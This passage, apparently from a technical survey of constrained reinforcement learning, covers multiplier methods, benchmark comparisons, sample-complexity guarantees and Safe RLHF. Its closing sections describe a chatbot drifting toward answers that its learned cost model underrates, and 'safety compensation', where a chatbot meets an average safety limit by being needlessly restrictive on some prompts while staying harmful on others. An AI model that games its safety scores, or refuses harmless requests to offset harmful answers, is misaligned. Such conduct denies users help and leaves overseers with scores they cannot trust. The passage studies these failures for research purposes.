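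There are 16 combinations of task and limit. Their results for the last 5 per cent of training give these counts:

| | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest reward within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Average cost above the limit | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the remaining case, all three methods exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the best one can change with the limit on the same task. When the robot had to push a box, for example, gradient ascent did best at a limit of 10 and PID at a limit of 25. Testing only one limit could therefore make either method look better.

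The counts favour automatic multipliers over fixed ones, especially since finding the fixed values took 250 training runs per task. Gradient ascent also exceeded the limit by less than the other methods did. Its average cost was never more than 11 per cent above the limit, whereas PID reached 27.5 on one task with a limit of 10. The study tested PID with only one setting of the coefficients and with the derivative term switched off, so this result may not apply to PID control in general.

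Averages also hide large differences between runs. On one running task with a limit of 400, the ten agents trained with the best fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Three methods from 2026

Three recent methods try to correct violations faster than a plain multiplier does. The evidence for each method comes from its own authors.

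CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, takes into account how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. If $g$ is the current violation and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, the shortest step back to the budget has a length of about $g/\|\nabla g\|$. For a robot that always takes Fast, the violation is 0.06 and each unit of $p$ changes it by 0.1, so the step is 0.6, which leads straight to 40 per cent Fast. Real estimates are noisy, so CSPO aims for only a fraction $\alpha$ of this step. It does so by raising the weight on cost to

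$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This is an augmented Lagrangian whose extra weight is larger where the cost responds weakly to the parameters. The extra weight disappears within the budget, so at $\lambda = 60$ every share of Fast from 0 to 40 per cent would still tie.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks, and plain PPO-Lagrangian did so on five. The paper's claim that CSPO consistently had the best returns in the running tasks doesn't hold for the half-cheetah, where CSPO's return was 2,008 and another method within the limit reached 2,871. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, although they also propose a way to set it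 automatically.

The method of Zhang and colleagues uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another idea from control engineering. It estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the shifting policy, and corrects $\lambda$ for that. It also tightens the budget gradually, starting from the agent's current cost. For a robot that starts on Fast, the target could begin at 0.10, fall to 0.084 after 10 updates and reach 0.042 after 50. PID control is a special case of the method.

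The paper reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations, but the gains vary a lot. With PPO, on a task where a car pushes a box, the agent was over the limit for 68 per cent of training with a plain multiplier, 62 per cent with PID and 42 per cent with ADRC. With another algorithm, TD3, on a racing-car task, the figures were 75, 73 and 71 per cent. Even in the better cases, the agent spent a large part of its training over the limit, which would be unacceptable for a robot learning on a real pavement.

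Yu and colleagues replace the bang-bang choice of $\lambda$ with a smooth one, which they call structural dual adaptation. At each update, they calculate $\lambda$ directly from the latest batch of episodes, and it becomes positive when

$$J_c(\pi) + m > d,$$

where $m$ is the average cost of the same episodes with more weight on those that earned a high reward. If all episodes cost about the same, the penalty starts at half the budget. The agent therefore slows down before it reaches the limit, especially if its most rewarding episodes are also its most dangerous. The catch is that the method is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the designer sets one of its parameters to a value that depends on $\lambda^*$, which the designer doesn't know.

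In five runs on a simulated ant with a cost limit of 25, the share of training over the limit fell from 38.7 per cent with a plain multiplier to 6.7 per cent with Yu and colleagues' method, with almost the same final reward (3,200 against 3,206). Yu and colleagues also report the best reward within the budget in all 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. These results are harder to interpret because the figures for the other methods come from archived runs. In one setting, the new method earned a reward of 19.5, while an archived agent with no cost limit earned 9.7. A limit can't raise the highest possible reward, so the gain must come from better learning or differences in the training set-up.

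The quality of the baseline matters just as much on simpler tasks. Three of the papers trained a hopping robot under a speed limit with the same software library and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the reward, with the cost in brackets:

| Paper | Plain multiplier | The paper's own method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belouadah and colleagues | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Yu and colleagues | 962 (14.0) | 1,682 (14.7) |
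| Spoor and colleagues | 1,683 (24.5) | none |

Both new methods look far better than the plain multiplier in their own papers, but the plain multiplier did equally well in the independent study by Spoor and colleagues. The papers may differ in training lengths and settings. For instance, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which may have helped the plain multiplier. Their figures cover only the end of training, so they don't test the claim that the newer methods spend less time over the limit during training.

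## What can be guaranteed with finite data and neural networks

Benchmark results show how an algorithm performed on particular simulated tasks. A designer deploying a delivery robot on a real street may also want a guarantee, a theorem that limits how far the robot can exceed its risk budget. Every such theorem rests on assumptions, and many of the guarantees hold only with a stated probability because the agent may have collected misleading data. A theorem may cover the last policy, a random draw from all the policies so far, or every policy the agent uses while learning. The most precise guarantees assume a small problem and a perfect simulator. Guarantees for neural networks cover larger problems but are much looser. A designer can also test the finished robot, which requires no assumptions about how it learned.

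### Learning from a simulator

Suppose a problem has $S$ states and $A$ actions, few enough to list in a table. The designer doesn't know the transition probabilities but has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The sample complexity is the number of simulator calls a method needs to find a good policy.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions of this task. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and its expected return may fall short of the best feasible return by the same amount. Strict feasibility allows the shortfall in return but no excess cost. One algorithm handles both versions:

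1. Call the simulator equally often for every state and action, and use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Loosen the budget slightly for relaxed feasibility, or tighten it slightly for strict feasibility.
3. Run the primal-dual method on the estimated model, solving for the best policy at each value of $\lambda$.
4. Return the mixture of all the policies from step 3.

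With probability $1-\delta$, the mixture meets the chosen requirement. The theorem doesn't cover the individual policies in the mixture, some of which may be far over budget, like the delivery robot's rounds on Fast. The number of samples grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so moving from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence multiplies it by about 2.3.

Three later papers extend these results. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) describes each state and action by $k$ numerical features, so the bound no longer depends on the number of states. It assumes that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features, which the designer must know in advance. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies endless tasks with limits on long-run averages.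 *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the simulator, so the agent has to learn from its own episodes of $H$ steps. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Unit | Small violations allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simulator, discounted | Calls | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
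| Simulator, linear features | Calls | $\dfrac{k^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Simulator, long-run averages | Calls | $\dfrac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Online, episodes of $H$ steps | Episodes | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

For long-run averages, $B$ bounds the expected number of steps before a policy settles into the states it keeps visiting, and $W$ bounds how much the starting state affects the totals. The proof for this row also requires a technical condition on how much the totals vary.

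In the first and last rows, the amount of data needed when small violations are allowed is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so adding a budget hardly increases it. Strict feasibility needs more data, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their figure for it in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Learning online can't be easier than learning with a simulator, because a designer could use the simulator to imitate an online learner.

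All four guarantees apply to mixtures of policies, which is a particular problem in endless tasks. Wei and colleagues draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it for ever. If a company used the 40/60 mixture this way, 40 per cent of its robots would always take Fast. The fleet would meet the budget on average, but each of those robots would have 2.5 times the permitted collision rate.

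### Why an exact limit needs more data

The Slater margin $\zeta$, the distance between the budget and the lowest achievable expected cost, appears only in the strict column. The reason is that the designer has to allow for errors in the estimated costs:

1. Suppose that the estimates may be wrong by up to $\Delta$. To be sure of meeting the real budget, the designer plans with a budget of $d-\Delta$.
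2. One way to meet the tighter budget is to follow the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This lowers the expected cost by $\Delta$.
3. The loss in return is therefore at most $R\Delta/\zeta$, where $R$ is the difference in return between the best feasible policy and the safest one.
4. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the designer needs estimates with an error of at most $\varepsilon\zeta/R$.
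5. Halving an error takes four times as many samples, so the number of samples grows with $R^2/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $R$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. This explains both the $\zeta^2$ in the table and the two extra powers of $1-\gamma$. With relaxed feasibility, an error of about $\varepsilon$ in the cost is acceptable, so the designer doesn't have to tighten the budget.

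For the delivery robot, planning with a budget of 0.039 instead of 0.04 lowers the expected reward by 0.06. Estimating a collision rate near 0.04 to within 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 150,000 trips. Suppose another robot has only two routes, one with no reward and 0.039 collisions per episode, and the other with a reward of 6 and exactly 0.04 collisions. The Slater margin is 0.001, so tightening the budget by 0.001 would reduce this robot's expected reward from 6 to 0. To lose no more than 0.06, the designer can tighten the budget by only 0.00001, and estimating a collision rate that precisely takes about 1.5 billion trips. If the designer accepted going over the budget by 0.001, 150,000 trips would be enough for this robot too.

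The figures in the table describe the worst case, so a small margin does not always have this large an effect. If the delivery robot's budget were 0.01, its Slater margin would be a quarter as large, but tightening the budget by 0.001 would still reduce its expected reward by 0.06.

The theorem of Liu, Yang and Vaswani shows the size of the effect with explicit constants. Let $f$ be the larger of two errors, one in finding the best policy for a given $\lambda$ and one in estimating its cost. With relaxed feasibility, the shortfall in return is at most $4f$ and the excess cost is at most $6f$. With strict feasibility, the excess cost is zero but the shortfall can reach

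$$\frac{16f}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 10$ this is $160f$, 40 times as large, so the same guarantee on return takes 1,600 times as many samples. The strict guarantee also requires $f \le \zeta/6$. The designer therefore needs a rough value for the margin before planning, and Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with additional simulator calls.

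### Violations that cancel

When an agent learns online, researchers measure its mistakes by its regret, the total shortfall in return over all the episodes so far. For a budget, the natural counterpart is the total excess cost, and there are two ways to add it up over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{net: } \Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\Bigr]_+ \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr]_+$$

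The net measure sums the values from all episodes and then replaces a negative total with zero, so cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones. The strong measure prevents this by replacing negative values with zero in each episode before summing.

Suppose the delivery robot learns for 1,000 episodes and switches between routes as the plain primal-dual method does, taking Fast in 400 episodes and Slow in 600. Each Fast episode exceeds the budget by 0.06, for a total of 24 over, and each Slow episode stays below it by 0.04, for a total of 24 under. The net violation is zero, but the strong violation is 24, and the robot was over budget in 40 per cent of its episodes.

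Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the net measure is unsuitable when an agent has to learn in the real world, because driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for a crash in the previous one. They are right, but the strong measure doesn't fully solve the problem. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip and takes Fast 40 per cent of the time has a strong violation of zero, yet it makes about the same trips as the robot that switches and hits about the same number of people. Everyone who meets the coin-tossing robot faces the same risk before the toss, whereas the switching robot exposes some people to a risk of 0.10 and others to none. The net measure therefore suits a budget set for a whole fleet, and the strong measure suits one meant to protect people in each episode.

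The strong measure also has a practical advantage. If training stops early, the designer has to deploy some policy, and a net violation of zero does not show whether the latest policy satisfies the constraint.

In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues partly deal with interruptions. With a chosen probability, their guarantee limits the average net excess after every episode simultaneously, and the limit shrinks roughly with one over the square root of the number of episodes. But the excess can be large for a long time, because their algorithm explores optimistically, by subtracting a bonus from the estimated cost of each action. The bonus is largest for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

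The formula for the bonus shows how long this can take. Suppose the delivery robot uses it, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent for the bonus. After 1,000 trips on Fast, the bonus is still about 0.2, so the algorithm treats Fast as if it had no collisions. The bonus falls below 0.06 only after about 14,500 trips. Until then, the algorithm estimates that Fast is within budget and takes it almost every time, causing about 1,450 collisions where the budget allows 580. The formula is deliberately conservative. A smaller bonus would end this phase sooner, but the theorem would no longer apply. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm also underestimates costs while the agent is learning, and they use the net measure. Their strict guarantee therefore covers only the final mixture, and the agent may exceed the budget while it is learning.

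### Learning without cancellation

An algorithm has sublinear regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode approaches zero. In 2020, Yonathan Efroni and colleagues showed that methods based on the linear program can achieve this for the strong measure. For Lagrangian methods, they could prove it only with cancellations. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that these methods' policies oscillate, so an individual policy may be far from meeting the budget. The paper proves a regret bound without cancellations for an augmented Lagrangian method, but each step of that method takes a lot of computation.

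Müller and colleagues were the first to prove sublinear strong regret for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. Their theorem covers small problems with episodes of fixed length, any number of constraints and unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm adds an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$ and also shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. For a single budget, the rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr),$$

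with $\lambda$ kept between zero and a maximum. Both changes damp the oscillation, so the latest policy approaches a single solution and the designer doesn't need a mixture.

That solution is slightly over budget. The multiplier stops changing when the shrinkage balances the violation, which happens at

$$J_c(\pi)-d = \tau\lambda.$$

For the delivery robot, $\lambda$ is close to 60, so a temperature of 0.0001 leaves an excess of 0.006, or 0.046 collisions per episode. A lower temperature reduces the excess but slows learning, because each update multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by about $1-\eta\tau$, which gets closer to 1 as the temperature $\tau$ falls. Müller and colleagues therefore choose the amount of regularisation based on the planned number of episodes. In their experiments in simple environments, this method's strong regret grew sublinearly, while that of methods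 without the extra terms did not.

A sublinear strong violation limits how often the agent can be far over budget. Suppose the total excess grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is 24 after 1,000 episodes. After 100,000 episodes it is 240, so the average excess per episode has fallen from 0.024 to 0.0024, and at most 24,000 episodes can have exceeded the budget by 0.01 or more. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe, and the worst episodes may well come at the start, when the agent has the least data.

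### What changes with a neural network?

A neural network can represent only some policies, and this can open a duality gap, a difference between the lowest upper limit from the Lagrangian and the best feasible return. Paternain and colleagues, who proved that the gap is zero for unrestricted policies, also limit the damage from using a network. Suppose that for every policy the network can represent another one that is close to it, in the sense that the differences in action probabilities add up to at most $\nu$ in any state. The dual optimum is then at most

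$$\bigl(B_r + \lambda_\nu B_c\bigr)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}$$

below the best return of an unrestricted policy. Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda_\nu$ is the optimal multiplier for a budget tightened by $B_c\nu/(1-\gamma)$.

The idea is to let the network imitate the best policy for the tighter budget. Its errors may raise the expected cost, but not above the original budget, and they lower the return by a bounded amount. The same argument bounds the duality gap. Both bounds contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, because the network can repeat its error at every step.

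Suppose Middle is closed and the delivery robot's network can set the share of Fast only to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The best policy within the budget takes Fast 25 per cent of the time and earns 5.5. The lowest upper limit is still 6.4, so the gap is 0.9. Since the nearest available share is never more than 12.5 percentage points away, $\nu$ is 0.25. With a single choice and no discounting, the theorem's limit is $(10 + 60 \times 0.10)\times 0.25 = 4$, which is correct but more than four times the actual gap.

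Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid by one of two bridges and required it to avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. They then made the policy coarser by forcing it to behave identically within groups of neighbouring squares. The gap widened as the groups grew, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

More neurons don't necessarily make $\nu$ small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that networks in this field usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A robot may need to pass an obstacle on the left 40 per cent of the time and on the right 60 per cent of the time. A bell curve has only one peak, so if the robot's steering angle follows one, a robot that often passes on both sides will also often drive straight at the obstacle. A larger network can calculate the mean more accurately but can't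 give the curve a second peak.

Paternain and colleagues also prove that the value of the dual problem converges under a primal-dual algorithm with a neural network, provided that the learning method comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every $\lambda$. Vaswani and colleagues point out that their own theorem instead bounds the shortfall in return and the excess cost of an actual policy. The difference matters because a correct dual value doesn't determine the policy, as the tie at $\lambda = 60$ showed.

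### A worst-case limit for every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) comes with a guarantee of a different kind. It covers each new policy during training and allows any set of policies, including those of a neural network. Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves the small constrained problem in each update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

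Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, not a probability, and $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step change in expected cost, as in the earlier limit based on KL divergence. The theorem involves no probability because it assumes exact expected values.

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

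This is more than the maximum discounted total of 100 for step costs of at most 1, so the guarantee is vacuous for these values. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, the designer would have to shrink $\delta$ to about 0.0000005. The limit is more useful for short tasks. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other values unchanged, it is about 1.3, compared with a maximum total of 10. With a single choice, as in the delivery example, it is zero.

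Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep every policy within the budget, provided that the first policy meets it. It replaces the trust region with a safety allowance that grows with the divergence from the old policy. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a policy one unit below the budget could move by a divergence of only about 0.0000005, unless the move was also predicted to reduce cost. Training would take far too long, so they chose the trust region.

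In practice, CPO does much better than its worst case. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, it exceeded a limit of 25 by at most 8.3. This evidence is only experimental, because the theorem doesn't cover the approximations and sampled estimates that CPO uses when it runs. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a margin in most of their experiments. They trained a model alongside the policy to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that probability to the real cost. This almost completely offset the approximation errors in their tests, but nothing guarantees that such a model will be accurate on a new task.

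### Local optima, flattering estimates and new conditions

A neural network usually learns by small adjustments, so it may settle on a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different policy would be better. For example, if a robot has to make two unfamiliar turns to reach a safer street, and making only one of them leads to a dead end, it may never find the street. If every route it knows exceeds the risk budget, the multiplier $\lambda$ will keep rising without making the robot safe. Paternain and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for every $\lambda$. For a large network, nobody can check this assumption without knowing the best policy.

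Another error comes from choosing a policy because its estimated cost is low. Suppose that 20 routes all have a true rate of 0.06 collisions per trip and that the designer estimates each rate from 100 trips. A single route has about a 28 per cent chance of showing four collisions or fewer, which would put its estimate within the budget of 0.04. The chance that at least one of the 20 routes appears to meet the budget is 99.8 per cent. Each estimate is correct on average, but the estimate for the chosen route is biased downwards, because the designer chose it partly because it had few collisions by chance.

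Learning algorithms search through many more than 20 policies. They often use a second network to predict future costs. The policy then drifts towards actions whose costs this network underestimates, and more optimisation makes the problem worse, as with errors in a reward model. For small problems, the proofs account for this bias. Vaswani and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to a grid of values and add small random amounts to the rewards, which lets them prove that the cost estimates are accurate for every policy their algorithm may select. No comparable argument covers a large network that the designer trains and evaluates on the same data.

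The third error arises when conditions change after training. If traffic on the Fast route raises its collision rate from 0.10 to 0.15, the 40/60 mixture has 0.06 collisions per episode instead of 0.04. More data from before the change would only have made the old estimate more precise. A policy trained in a simulator has the same problem from the start, because the guarantee applies to simulated streets. Liu, Yang and Vaswani mention the simulator CARLA as a stand-in for real driving. Their theorem would limit a policy's costs in CARLA, but it doesn't address how well CARLA represents pedestrians.

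### Testing the finished policy

A designer can avoid some of these problems by testing the policy after training. The test has to use new episodes, because the policy may have looked safe only by chance on the training episodes. The test doesn't depend on whether the policy came from a network, whether training found the best policy, or how accurate the cost predictions were.

The simplest test is to run the robot for enough episodes without a collision. If the true collision rate were 0.04 or more, the probability of no collisions in $n$ independent episodes would be at most $0.96^n$, which falls below 5 per cent at $n = 74$. Seventy-four collision-free episodes therefore support a rate below 0.04 with 95 per cent confidence. A rate of 0.001 requires 2,995 such episodes. The number required is roughly three divided by the rate.

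A policy that uses its whole budget will almost always fail this test. The 40/60 mixture has only a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 74 episodes without a collision. A longer test can allow some collisions, up to 29 in 1,000 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. Even so, a policy with a true collision rate of 0.03 needs about 2,200 episodes to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

These numbers apply to yes-or-no costs. If the cost of an episode can be anything between 0 and 1, the designer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the true average by adding a margin to the observed one. For 95 per cent confidence, the margin is

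$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

or about 0.039 for 1,000 episodes. The observed average could then be at most about 0.0013, so a robot with yes-or-no costs could have only one collision in 1,000 episodes, instead of 29. The inequality is so strict because it allows for every possible distribution of costs in the range. The margin also grows in proportion to the range. On the route where crashes cost 40, it would be 1.5 for 1,000 episodes, and the designer would need 1.5 million episodes to reduce it to 0.04.

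Philip Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build such a test into the learning algorithm. It uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute an upper confidence limit on that policy's undesirable behaviour. If the limit is too high, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. The designer can calculate the limit with Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test, which estimates the spread of the costs from the data and usually gives a much smaller margin.

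The t-test is approximate, and it is least reliable for rare disasters. The crash route has a 90 per cent chance of producing no crash in 100 episodes. If that happens, all the observed costs are zero, so the estimated spread is also zero and the t-test gives an upper limit of zero, although the route's expected cost is 0.04. For the same data, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of about 4.9, which is too high to be useful for approving the robot but does not understate the expected cost.

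With any of these tests, "95 per cent confidence" applies to the procedure, not to the policy that passed. If a designer tests 20 policies that are all slightly over budget, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 64 per cent. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent, the designer can require 99.75 per cent confidence from each test. For a budget of 0.04, this raises the number of clean episodes needed per policy from 74 to 147.

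The episodes must also be independent and resemble those after deployment. The faulty map causes scrapes on only 4 per cent of days, so a test of 74 trips on a single day has a 96 per cent chance of finding no scrapes. The designer would have to test the robot on 74 separate days.

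## When the cost function is itself learned

All the tests of the delivery robot assume that somebody can count its collisions. Developers can't count a chatbot's harmful answers in the same way, because whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. People can't read every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers collect judgements on a sample and train a second neural network, the cost model, to predict those judgements. The cost model then scores every answer, and the budget limits the average score.

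If $C$ is the true harm of an answer and $\hat C$ is its score, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[C - \hat C].$$

The budget, and any theorem about it, limits only the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's average error on the trained chatbot's answers. This error can be large even if the cost model is highly accurate on the labelled answers, because training shifts the chatbot towards answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) traces the same problem in reward models to limited training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use.

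### How Safe RLHF turns judgements into a cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, presented what they believed was the first combination of constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their method has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
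2. The crowdworkers also compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to "How to become a serial killer" can win the first comparison and lose the second.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels.
4. The primal-dual method trains the chatbot for a high average reward. It adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost.

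Asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately made their judgements more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The safe/unsafe labels are essential because comparisons alone can't support a budget. The cost model predicts that people will judge answer $y$ more harmful than answer $y'$ to the same prompt $x$ with probability

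$$\sigma\bigl(\hat C(x,y) - \hat C(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. A pair of harmless answers and a pair of dangerous ones could therefore get the same two scores, so a limit on the average score would not limit how dangerous the answers are. Dai and colleagues solve this by treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer that has a cost of zero. The predicted probability that people call an answer unsafe is then $\sigma(\hat C)$, which is 88 per cent for a score of 2 and 12 per cent for a score of −2.

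Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for every possible answer, they limited the average score instead and added a parameter for tightening the limit. An episode is one answer to one prompt, so the expected cumulative cost is the average score. The method doesn't cover harm that builds up over a long conversation, and they list this as future work.

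### Results, and a comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, in three successive rounds. They collected new judgements in each round and, from the second round on, also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original chatbot's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human judges also rated the final chatbot as more helpful than the original.

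These figures come from people, so they are better evidence than the cost model's own scores. The cost model classified 95.6 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the later rounds. To see how much harm such a model could miss, suppose it misclassifies 15 per cent of both harmful and harmless answers. If 53 per cent of a chatbot's answers were harmful, and it stopped giving any answer the model flags but kept the rest in the same proportions, about 17 per cent of its answers would still be harmful and the model would flag none of them. The actual chatbot did much better, and the new prompts and labels in each round probably helped.

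Dai and colleagues also trained chatbots on a fixed objective of reward minus $\nu$ times cost, with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare these chatbots with the original one. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either reward or cost at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

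This doesn't show that every fixed weight is inferior. The training also penalises KL divergence from the original chatbot, and this penalty breaks ties as an entropy bonus does, so with perfect training a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would produce the same chatbot as the budget. The best weight may lie between two of the values tested, or changing the weight during training may itself help a neural network learn.

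Later researchers have mostly kept this formulation and changed how they solve it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as the standard constrained problem for language models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images, using the same alternating updates, and reports gains of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the chatbot generates its answer. It also describes two other successors. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

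### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

A learned cost model can give negative scores, unlike a collision count. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers with scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". A chatbot can meet the limit by being needlessly restrictive on some prompts while remaining harmful on others.

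They demonstrated the problem with a chatbot whose average score was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer, since it already met the limit. Their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), did reduce the number of unsafe answers. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R - \lambda \max(\hat C, 0)\bigr] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

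where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The answer with a score of −10 now contributes a cost of zero, so it can't offset the other answer's 5. RePO trains safe answers only for helpfulness. The weight $\lambda$ rises with the average excess and never falls, but it has a maximum.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning and also limits the average cost. The table shows the change in the average reward score and the share of answers that each judge rated safe.

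| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

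The two judges were given largely different prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The gap between them for Alpaca-7B grew from 20 percentage points before training to 39 after Safe RLHF. It would widen like this if the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the cost model, but GPT-4's prompts may also have been harder to answer safely.

The stricter requirement creates a theoretical problem. Since $\max(\hat C,0)$ is never negative, no policy can bring its average below zero. The Slater margin is therefore zero, and the earlier upper bound on the optimal multiplier becomes infinite. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that strong duality very probably fails. Once $\lambda$ reaches its maximum, RePO is a fixed penalty on harmful answers, whose size the designer has to choose. In the experiments, 3.9 per cent of answers for Alpaca and 8.5 per cent for Llama remained unsafe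 even according to the cost model.

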